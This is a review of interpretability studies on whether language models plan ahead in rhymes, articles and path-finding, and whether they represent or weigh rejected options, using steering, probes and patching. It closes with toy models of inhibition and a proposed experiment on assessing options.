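Rhyming requires planning further ahead than choosing an article such as "a" or "an" does. Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics and had the Qwen3 models write the second lines. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60 percent of the time. Its attribution graphs usually show little sign of planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of the line, features that detect this position make attention heads draw on the end of the first line, where features for the rhyme sound are active. The heads carry information about that sound forward, which raises the scores of rhyming words.

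To test for forward planning, the researchers multiplied the activity of the original rhyme features by −3 at the end of the first line and added features for a different rhyme there at seven times their usual strength. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. In the 8B and 14B models, the earlier words of that line also changed more than random sampling would explain.

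A change in the earlier words counts as backward planning only if the new words also make the new rhyme more likely. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines and had the steered model fill it in. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both. They conclude that the models plan rhymes forward but show little backward planning.

*What's the plan?* again reports backward planning in every model. The study used ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight" or "-ing", with 105 first lines for each. When steered toward a different rhyme family at the last word of the first line, most models used the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. In one couplet, steering changed Gemma-2-9B's second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

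The researchers tested whether the words of the second line lead up to the rhyme by deleting the first line and the second line's last word, then having the model complete what was left. Without the first line, "And stood for years, enduring every" should produce "trick" more often than other lines do only if its own words favour "trick". In all 23 models, the completions belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to the original one.

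The two tests probably gave different results because Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in the prompt, so the model could still look up the sound it had to match. When they turned the steering off, the model returned to the original rhyme about 60 percent of the time, even though the second line had been written for the new rhyme. Such a strong cue would make slight preparation in the second line hard to detect, so deleting the first line gives a more sensitive test.

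But a model could pass the more sensitive test by preparing only the last few words. "Light" is a likely word after "bathed in a golden", whether or not the model had prepared for it at the start of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found some features that appear to work over this short range, including one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they steered models with such features in the middle of unrelated stories, the models sometimes produced a whole phrase that suited the word. But even in the 14B model, only about 10 percent of outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the words before it to fit. The results of both studies are therefore consistent with models often preparing for a rhyme a few words ahead but rarely a whole line ahead.

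### The end of the word or the end of the line

Where researchers steer the model affects how strong the evidence for planning is. The last word of the first line contains the sound that the model has to match. If steering makes the state at "brick" resemble the state at "pain", the model may process the first line as if it ended in "pain" and choose a rhyme only at the end of the second line. Steering at that word can therefore change the rhyme without changing any plan. The line break has no sound of its own, so rhyme information there is better evidence that the model has prepared something in advance.

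Ma and Rui compared the line break with the first word of the second line in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the model's rhyme word, which came on average eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequency. In couplets, probes found a clear signal of the rhyme word at the line break in the largest model of each family. In Gemma-3, the line-break probe outscored the first-word probe by 0.11 at 1B parameters and by 0.38 at 27B.

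The researchers then used activation patching to test whether the models rely on this information. For example, they took a prompt whose first line ended in "fright", replaced one of its states with the corresponding state from a prompt whose first line ended in "fear", and checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear". The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they replaced the states at one position in every layer.

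| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. When Ma and Rui patched its layers one at a time, the last word had a strong effect in early layers. Around layer 30, that effect dropped sharply and the effect of the line break rose, peaking at 0.63 at layer 33 (95 percent confidence interval 0.48 to 0.78). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could read the rhyme at the line break, but changing the state there had almost no effect.

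Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the information to the line break. Ma and Rui ranked heads by how much they attended from the line break to the last word, then replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked ones. Replacing up to three heads did almost nothing, but replacing five changed the rhyme 46 percent of the time. In a stricter test, they replaced only what these heads had picked up from the last word. This changed the rhyme 57 percent of the time, about 90 percent of the effect of replacing the whole state at the best layer. Replacing randomly chosen heads had no effect.

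These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, and at layer 33 the rate ranged from 0.40 to 0.90 across pairs. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain, though the contrast with the other models is too large to be sampling error. The prompts also included the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and the researchers counted only the final rhyme, so the experiment tests forward planning but not backward planning.

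*What's the plan?* found strong steering at the line break in Gemma-2-9B as well as Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma-2, so this doesn't conflict with their result. In Gemma-2-9B, two attention heads drew on both the last word and the line break. The researchers picked four couplets in which steering changed a word partway through the second line, and replaced only these two heads' outputs with the ones they would have had under steering. This recovered 59 to 93 percent of steering's effect on the next word. The result is direct evidence that rhyme information affects the words before the rhyme, although four examples can't show how common this is.

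A model that doesn't use the line break may still plan, since its heads can get the rhyme later from the last word of the first line. Even Gemma-3-27B seems able to use either position. *What's the plan?* reports that it still planned well when the researchers blocked attention to either one alone, but not when they blocked both. Ma and Rui's result therefore shows where a model keeps the information it uses, and a negative result at the line break doesn't mean that the model chooses a rhyme only when it reaches the last word of the second line.

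### The results side by side

| Study | Models | Task | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | One couplet | Subtract features for the later word | Improvisation |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 60 coding tasks | Subtract features for the later word | Planning in 13, improvisation in 11, no verdict on 36 |
| *What’s the plan?* | 23 models, 1B to 32B | "A" or "an" before an answer | Steer towards another noun and measure the shift in articles | Backward planning in all models |
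| *What’s the plan?* | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Couplets | Steer the rhyme, then complete the line without the first line | Forward and backward planning in all models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | "A" or "an" before a noun | Count correct articles; remove or boost features for the noun | Reliable at 14B, partial at 4B and 8B |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Couplets from 985 first lines | Steer the rhyme, then complete the line with the first line present | Forward planning in larger models, little backward planning |
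| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Couplets | Patch the state at the line break | Causal effect only in Gemma-3-27B |

Larger models generally did better on these tests, but size alone doesn't predict the result. Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B but made almost no use of the line break. Ma and Rui do not establish why the Gemma model differs. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model learns to plan for a particular kind of task when that task is common enough in training and the model has enough capacity to learn it. This would explain why one model can plan an article but not a couplet.

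Hanna and Ameisen also point out that ordinary training gives little reward for planning. A model that predicts "a" before "accountant" is penalized for the wrong article, but it then receives the correct "an" from the training text before predicting the noun, so it doesn't have to continue from its own mistake. Training in which a model writes whole answers and is scored on the result may create more pressure to plan, though none of the four studies tested this directly.

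### One planned word at a time

Most of these experiments follow a single planned word or sound, which limits what they can show about weighing options. For each article prompt, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features representing the expected noun, such as "accountant", but didn't search for a second noun the model might have used instead. Their couplet experiment used two rhymes, but the second came from a different poem. Ma and Rui also took their second rhyme from another prompt. Their probes scored every word in the vocabulary, but they trained and graded the probes only on the word the model went on to write.

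The interventions also make it hard to tell whether one candidate affects another. To steer a model from "eye" to "heart", *What's the plan?* subtracted the average state for "eye" and added the one for "heart" at the same time. Hanna and Ameisen likewise weakened the old rhyme while strengthening the new one. If the old candidate then becomes less likely, this direct reduction may be the only reason, so the result isn't evidence that the candidates inhibit each other.

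*What's the plan?* comes closer to testing a choice between plausible options when it uses questions that either of two nouns could answer. For example, "elephant" and "whale" both fit a question about which large mammal is endangered. Steering changed the answer more effectively on these questions than on questions that pointed to one noun. One would expect this if the two nouns started with similar support, since a small change would then be enough to put either one ahead. It would happen whether the model compared the nouns or merely added up the support for each.

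The same study also tested steering between two rhyme words, "night" and "light". Steering at the line break changed the probability of a word by at most 20 percent in Gemma-2-9B and 50 percent in Gemma-3-27B, less than steering between rhyme families did. These models may therefore have selected a sound but not yet a word at the line break. If so, "night" and "light" would not yet be separate candidates there, and the choice between them would come later in the line.

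The clearest case of two competing plans comes from the base version of Gemma-2-2B. In the tetrahedral number task, Nainani and colleagues found features for "2", which belongs to the correct formula, and features for a minus sign, which leads to a wrong one. The model wrote the wrong formula, but it wrote the correct one when they suppressed the minus-sign features, much as Claude switched to "habit" when researchers suppressed "rabbit". Nainani and colleagues didn't report whether this suppression made the features for "2" more active, so the two plans could have strengthened independently, with the stronger one determining the output.

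## Unchosen options, and what weighing them would require

The planning experiments could find a word that the model later wrote. A model that weighs options must also represent at least one option it rejects, which never appears in the output. Artificial tasks make rejected options easier to find, because researchers can list every correct answer in advance and then search the model's internal states for any it didn't give.

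### A second route through a graph

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers built like the smallest version of GPT-3 to find paths through graphs. Each prompt listed pairs of connected nodes in random order, and the model had to write a path from node 1 to node 2. Each graph had two correct paths, such as 1–11–8–2 and 1–17–13–2, and one decoy. The three paths shared no intermediate nodes, so information about one couldn't be mistaken for information about another.

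The researchers wanted to know whether the states before the answer carried information about the correct path that the model then didn't use. Those states contain far too many numbers to compare directly, so an auxiliary network sorted them into at most 1,024 codes. Another network did the same for whole paths. The researchers then counted how often each state code $s$ occurred with each path code $r$, and calculated the mutual information:

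$$I(S;R) = \sum_{s,r} p(s,r)\,\log\frac{p(s,r)}{p(s)\,p(r)}$$

The mutual information between the state code and a path is zero if knowing the code doesn't help predict the path. For graphs that the model solved, the table shows the mutual information for the unused correct path divided by the mutual information for the decoy. Some models were trained to predict only the next token, and others to predict several upcoming tokens at once.

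| Training | Ratio, paths of 4 nodes | Accuracy | Ratio, paths of 6 nodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the states carried more information about the unused path than about the decoy. The difference was much smaller for long paths.

A ratio doesn't show how much information there was. A ratio of 7.6 could come from states that carried only 0.076 bits about the unused path and 0.01 bits about the decoy. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues warn against reading much into the absolute amounts, which depend on the compression. Their method also gives only averages over many graphs.

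The information may also be a by-product of finding the path the model wrote. On short paths, the states before the answer carried more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. The researchers compare this to a person working backwards from the goal. A search that starts from node 2 could find both correct paths before selecting one.

The model also had little to weigh, because both paths were correct and equally long. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues describe a good planner as one that keeps several futures available and compares them. Their ratio measures only whether an unused path is still present, and they didn't intervene to find out whether that path affects the choice.

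### Inferring the rejected option by elimination

An option that is worse than the chosen one makes a better test, since rejecting it could involve an assessment. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) gave problems with such an option to Gemma-4-31B-it, an open Google model. Each prompt described two possible first moves, A and B, leading to separate branches with different rewards at the end. Gemma had to answer with the letter of the better move. In a preliminary check with branches four steps long, it did so in 48 of 60 cases.

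Sion then trained a probe on Gemma's internal state just before the answer. The probe had to pick, from six labels, the second state along the branch that Gemma had not chosen. Each problem was paired with one that had the same better move but a different unchosen branch, and the probe succeeded only if it was right about both. Independent random guesses would succeed 1/36 of the time, or 0.028.

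Sion decided before the main test that the probe had to beat four simpler methods to count as a success, but it beat only one. The probe's success rate on 293 pairs was 0.020, compared with 0.195 for a method that used seven features of the text and Gemma's answer, with no access to Gemma's internal states.

This failure is weak evidence about Gemma because the probe was unreliable. It recognised labels by the fixed vectors that Gemma assigns to their tokens, and later checks showed that it couldn't reliably find even labels stated in the prompt. When Sion instead used Gemma's states from where the model read each label, the success rate on development data rose to 0.688.

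The better probe exposed a flaw in the task. Only two labels belonged to the second step, one on each branch. If those labels are K and M, and Gemma's state shows that K is on the chosen branch, a probe can output "M" without finding any information about the unchosen branch. A control that used this kind of elimination was correct 81.8% of the time, more often than the probe meant to detect the unchosen state directly.

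To block the shortcut, Sion gave each branch two continuations, only one of which led to a reward. Within each pair of problems, Sion swapped the labels on two lines of the prompt, which moved the reward on the unchosen branch to its other continuation. The chosen branch stayed the same. The changed lines came after the point where Gemma read the two candidate labels, so its states at that point were identical in both problems. A method that uses only those states and Gemma's answer must pick the same continuation both times, so it can be right at most half the time.

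Sion's probe was also given the state just before the answer, which could reflect the change. It was right 52.1 percent of the time, which is not reliably better than 50 percent (the 95 percent interval was 48.0 to 55.7). The same approach picked out a label on the chosen branch from twelve candidates 88.6 percent of the time and identified that branch's continuation 75.6 percent of the time, so it could read similar information about the branch the model chose.

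When the changed lines came before the candidate labels, accuracy on the unchosen continuation rose to 0.703. Gemma's states can therefore carry some information about a rejected branch, depending on the order of the text. But the probe may be combining clues that Gemma never combines. All the results with the redesigned problems are exploratory. Sion decided against a confirmatory test because, even with 600 sets of problems, it would have had only about a 35 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed.

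A model may not need to follow the rejected branch to choose well. It could start from the largest reward and trace it back to A or B. This would explain both Gemma's correct answers and the missing signal, and it would involve no weighing. However, one type of probe on one model can't show that the information was absent.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' positive result doesn't conflict with this, because the two studies tested different things. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used models that had learned only path-finding, and measured all the states before the answer. Sion used a general-purpose model and looked for extra information at the last position before the answer.

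### Answers that are still open

In longer texts, researchers can estimate which answers a model might still give by stopping it partway and sampling many continuations. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) did this with sentences that can have two grammatical structures, and found that models could produce continuations for both. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) used sampling to track GPT-3.5's likely final answer token by token. At some single tokens, confidence in an answer jumped from low to high.

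Samples show that several answers are possible, but not that the model represents them before it writes them, because random sampling will produce different answers whether or not it does. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares samples with the internal states of Llama-3.2 3B Instruct as it works through questions step by step.

Probes were trained to predict, from Llama's state at one token, how often the sampled continuations would end in each answer. On ten algebra problems, their error (KL divergence) was 0.11 at layer 8, compared with 1.53 for treating every answer as equally likely. But a probe on a different model, Gemma-2 2B, given only Llama's text, had an error of 0.19. Most of the information was therefore available from the text, and Llama's own states added a modest amount. Part of the gap could also arise because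 Gemma is smaller and processes the text less well.

The researchers also tried steering the model at each token. One question gave the price at which a book sells for a 10 percent profit and asked about the profit or loss at a lower price. The right answer was a 3 percent profit. Steering towards the right answer often worked until Llama wrote the word "loss", and almost never worked afterwards. Over four examples, steering success had an average correlation of 0.64 with the probability that the model would reach the answer without steering.

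Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best while other paths are still available. But the same change in log-odds moves a probability of 50 percent much further than one of 1 percent, which could produce a similar correlation. The model's commitment may also lie in the text it has already written, since every token after "loss" can draw on that word. The results are consistent with a model that represents both answers, but also with one whose state merely makes one answer more or less likely.

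### Several candidates in one reading

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports more direct signs of unspoken candidates. The Anthropic researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the Jacobian lens just before Claude gave it as the answer. Across 14 categories with ten possible answers each, the lens usually ranked the answers in much the same order as the model's output scores, especially in later layers. Claude's internal state therefore contained varying degrees of support for answers it didn't give. When the researchers swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", Claude named rugby instead.

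But a ranked list of sports can also represent one thing, the category "sport", weighted towards soccer. The researchers found this pattern when Claude read lists of 80 words. After only "shark", the lens already showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the words all came from one category, nearly all 80 soon appeared near the top of the lens at some layer, including words Claude hadn't read yet. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had read were present at any point, and only one or two at a single layer. The paper interprets the longer set as representing the shared category.

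A similar doubt applies to numbers. While Claude silently counted the characters in a line of 40, the lens showed "forty" alongside 39, 41 and 43. These could be four candidates or one imprecise estimate.

In another experiment, Claude read a record of choices between A and B that ended in A. It was told that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. The lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and words such as "switch" after a sad one. The strategy that didn't fit the outcome was not strongly present, although the prompt named both. Swapping the directions for the two strategies reversed Claude's choice. This is good evidence that the represented strategy guided the choice, but the lens reading came after Claude had apparently selected the strategy, so it doesn't show how Claude selected it.

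The researchers also put two candidates into one position. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they replaced the country's input vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors. In early layers, the state changed gradually with the proportions of the mixture. From about 38 percent of the way through the layers, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them at some proportion. Mutual inhibition could turn a mixed input into a nearly exclusive reading in this way, but so could a component whose response rises steeply once its input passes a threshold.

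### What deliberation adds to representation

Rats sometimes stop at a junction in a maze and look towards one path and then another, a behaviour researchers call vicarious trial and error. The neuroscientist David Redish reviewed this behaviour in 2016. In an experiment published in 2007, he and Adam Johnson recorded from cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, and decoded which location the cells represented. As Sion describes it, the decoded location briefly ran ahead of the rat at difficult junctions, sometimes along one route and then along the other.

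These sweeps are evidence that the rat's brain represents places it might go. To deliberate, the rat would also have to assess what each route offers and choose by comparing those assessments. A pause at the junction doesn't prove that the rat does this, and a rat that runs straight on may still have information about both routes.

Sion separates three claims about a model's representation of possible futures:

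- **Content:** the internal states contain information about a possible future.
- **Process:** the model constructs or updates that information during the task.
- **Guidance:** the information contributes causally to the choice.

Each claim needs its own evidence. A probe can support the first claim, but the last requires an intervention. A transformer's layers are successive steps of computation, so a candidate word's rise and fall across them doesn't by itself amount to representing one possible future and then another.

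Even all three together fall short of weighing. The "rabbit" features in Claude carry information about a later word, the model constructs them from the rhyme, and they guide the line. This could happen in the same way if "habit" were not represented at all. Weighing options would require these further findings:

1. The internal states carry separate information about at least two options.
2. For each option, some internal quantity changes when the option becomes better or worse for the task, and changes little when the option only becomes more familiar.
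3. Changing this quantity for either option can change the choice, and whether it does depends on the quantity for the other option.

### Weighing, competition or refinement

The best argument for calling the layer-by-layer process weighing compares it to human decisions. Psychologists often model quick choices as a race in which evidence for each option accumulates until one total is high enough. If this is how people weigh evidence, a network that keeps similar totals is arguably weighing too. The network's totals can also respond to relevant facts. The carrot in the couplet may have added support for "rabbit", and when Claude answered the question about the end of the Second World War, attention heads scored all three years on one scale.

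The usual human experiments, though, supply evidence about the options themselves, such as dots drifting left or right, whereas a word's logit can rise for reasons unrelated to its merits. In the naming task, for example, an extra mention of Mary counted against that name.

Someone who thinks candidates only compete will regard this as the normal case. On this view, candidates gain support from copying, word frequency and association, and the one with the highest total wins. This account needs few assumptions, and it explains why "habit" appeared when researchers suppressed "rabbit". But support is hard to separate from assessment. Training rewards logits that reflect how well each word fits the text, so a logit that combines many relevant clues is already a rough assessment of fit. To show that a model doesn't assess its candidates, one would have to show that the clues it uses don't track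 how well the candidates fit.

Another description is iterative inference, in which the layers refine a single estimate and the separate candidates come from the readout. A forecaster who revises tomorrow's temperature from 18 to 21 degrees passes through 19 and 20 without treating them as rivals. Claude's neighbouring character counts could work the same way. "Rabbit" and "habit" are harder to describe this way, because when the features for one were suppressed, the other remained and Claude wrote a different line leading up to it.

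Refinement is also compatible with both weighing and competition, since either could steadily improve the prediction. Part of the disagreement between weighing and competition is about whether candidates affect one another inside the network.

### Two networks with identical curves

A small model shows why lens readings can't answer this. Let $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ be the scores of candidates A and B after layer $\ell$, and let each layer add $u$ to A and $v$ to B. If the candidates don't interact, then

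$$a_{\ell+1} = a_\ell + u, \qquad b_{\ell+1} = b_\ell + v$$

and the gap between them, $d_\ell = a_\ell - b_\ell$, changes by a constant amount:

$$d_{\ell+1} = d_\ell + u - v$$

Under mutual inhibition of strength $k$, each candidate also loses a fraction $k$ of its rival's score:

$$a_{\ell+1} = a_\ell + u - k\,b_\ell, \qquad b_{\ell+1} = b_\ell + v - k\,a_\ell$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

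$$d_{\ell+1} = (1 + k)\,d_\ell + u - v$$

The larger the gap, the faster it now grows. With $k = 0.1$, a small initial lead becomes about 17 times as large over 30 layers, even if the layers otherwise add equal amounts to both candidates. This is one way a nearly even mixture of two countries could become a clear preference for one.

The table follows two candidates that both start at 10, with $u = 2$, $v = 1$ and $k = 0.1$.

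| After layer | Score of A | Score of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 11.00 | 10.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12.00 | 9.90 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 13.01 | 9.70 | 3.31 |
| 4 | 14.04 | 9.40 | 4.64 |

A network without any interaction between A and B would produce the same numbers if its four layers added 1, 1, 1.01 and 1.03 to A, and 0, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3 to B (rounded). On a lens plot, A's growing lead and B's decline would still look like inhibition. The additions can differ because each layer of a transformer has its own weights. Any pair of curves can be explained this way, so the change-of-mind curves for Springfield and Chicago can't show whether support for one city pushed the other down.

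In this example, A's score rises at every layer even with inhibition. Inhibition means a candidate's score ends up lower than it would have with a weaker rival, so the score doesn't have to fall from one layer to the next.

### Raising one candidate midway

An intervention can tell the two networks apart. Suppose a researcher adds 2 to B's score after layer 2 and lets the remaining layers run. The table shows how the scores after layer 4 differ from those in the undisturbed run. It also includes another possible arrangement, in which a component at each layer reads B's score and lowers it by 10 percent.

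| Arrangement | Change in A's score | Change in B's score | Change in A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 0 | +2.00 | −2.00 |
| A component reads B and lowers B | 0 | +1.62 | −1.62 |
| Mutual inhibition | −0.40 | +2.02 | −2.42 |

A's probability falls in all three cases, but its score falls only under mutual inhibition. Copy suppression belongs in the middle row because the attention head responds to a strong candidate by lowering that candidate's own score.

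The psychologists Marius Usher and James McClelland combined the last two arrangements in 2001, in a model of human choice called the leaky competing accumulator. Each option has a running total that gains from incoming evidence, leaks away in proportion to its own size, and loses a fraction of its rivals' totals. Random noise affects every total, and none can fall below zero. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the leak, then without the noise and the floor at zero the gap follows

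$$d_{\ell+1} = (1 + k - \lambda)\,d_\ell + u - v$$

When the leak and the inhibition are equally strong, they cancel, and the gap grows as it would with neither. So inhibition may be present even when a plot of the gap is a straight line, and a steepening curve doesn't prove that it is.

Usher and McClelland's model applies the same rule from moment to moment, and psychologists can test it against response times and errors over many trials. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, each with different weights, so the curve of a candidate word's score across layers reveals far less about how the candidates interact. The comparison still helps classify mechanisms. Copy suppression resembles the model's leak, and researchers would need to find inhibition between the candidates' totals.

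To run this test in a real model, the researcher should choose a direction for B that is perpendicular to A's unembedding column, and count only what later components add. A direction that partly opposes A's would lower A's score at once, before any later layer had responded. The direction must also work as support for B in later components, which B's unembedding column may not do in the middle of a network.

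Normalisation can mimic inhibition too. Suppose a state has length 5, with 3 units along A's direction and 1 along B's, and the two directions are perpendicular. Raising B's part to 3 lengthens the state to about 5.7. When the state is rescaled to length 1, A's part is 0.52 instead of 0.60, although no component responded to B. Every layer of a standard transformer rescales what it reads, so components that support A may also respond less. As a control, the researcher could add 2.8 units along an unrelated perpendicular direction, which would lengthen the state by the same amount. If A's score falls just as far, the fall isn't evidence that B inhibits A.

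A researcher who finds a real effect could use direct logit attribution to locate the components that lower A's logit, then ablate them and repeat the test. Raising A and measuring B would show whether the inhibition is mutual. Even mutual inhibition isn't weighing, though, because a common word could suppress a better but rarer one just by starting with more support.

### Whether softmax counts as comparison

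The softmax at the end of the network makes the outcome between two candidate tokens depend on both their scores, since the difference between their logits determines the odds of one against the other. A program that always picks the most probable token also literally compares the scores. If this is enough to count as comparison, every language model selects by comparison, and the only remaining question is whether it assesses the options.

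Weighing options arguably requires more than this. The softmax comes after the last layer, so no component can use its result before the program picks a token. If "Rome" and "Paris" are almost tied, the network can't do further computation to separate them at that point. The softmax also works the same way on any numbers. It treats a logit that is high because a word is common the same as an equally high one that reflects a careful assessment, so the comparison alone doesn't show whether the candidates were assessed.

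Attention heads also use a softmax, but inside the network, where later layers can use the result. The attention scores behind Claude's multiple-choice answer are therefore a better candidate for an internal comparison of options than the final softmax.

### Changing an option's merits

A test of whether a model assesses its options should make one option better or worse while keeping the words equally familiar. For example, a prompt could state that the red bus takes 20 minutes, the blue bus takes 30, and Maya wants to arrive as soon as possible, then end just before naming the colour of the bus she takes. Changing the red bus's time to 40 minutes makes it the worse choice, while "red" still appears as often and in the same places. A separate change could add an irrelevant sentence about the red bus, making the word "red" more prominent without making the bus faster.

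The table shows what three simple networks would do. All the scores are relative to those of unrelated words.

| Change to the prompt | Scores reflect only familiarity | Each bus assessed separately | Buses compared inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The red bus becomes slower | No change | "Red" falls | "Red" falls and "blue" rises |
| The prompt mentions the red bus again | "Red" rises | Little change | Little change |

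In the middle column, the choice can still switch to the blue bus because the final softmax compares the two scores. If the score of "blue" rises when only the red bus has changed, this indicates that information about the red bus affects the score of "blue" inside the network.

The test needs several variations to rule out shortcuts. If the right answer always has the smaller number, the model could just favour the colour next to that number, so Maya should want the longest ride in half the prompts. Swapping the colours would control for a general preference for "red", and swapping the order of the sentences would control for position.

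Correct answers would still not show how the model reached them. The next step would be to find an internal quantity that tracks how well each bus suits Maya, and to patch it from one prompt into another. Suppose the red bus takes 20 minutes in the first prompt and 40 in the second. Copying only the red bus's assessment from the second prompt into the first should make the model choose the blue bus if the blue bus takes 30 minutes, but not if it takes 50. That result would show that the model uses the red bus's assessment and that the effect of this assessment depends on the alternative. Repeating the experiment with the blue bus's assessment would test whether the same is true of it.

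Passing this test would show that a model can weigh options when the prompt states their merits. The same model might still choose between "rabbit" and "habit" by adding up the support for each, so rhyme choices would need a separate test. One version could change the first line so that "habit" suits the meaning better, while keeping the rhyme and the earlier mentions of both words the same.
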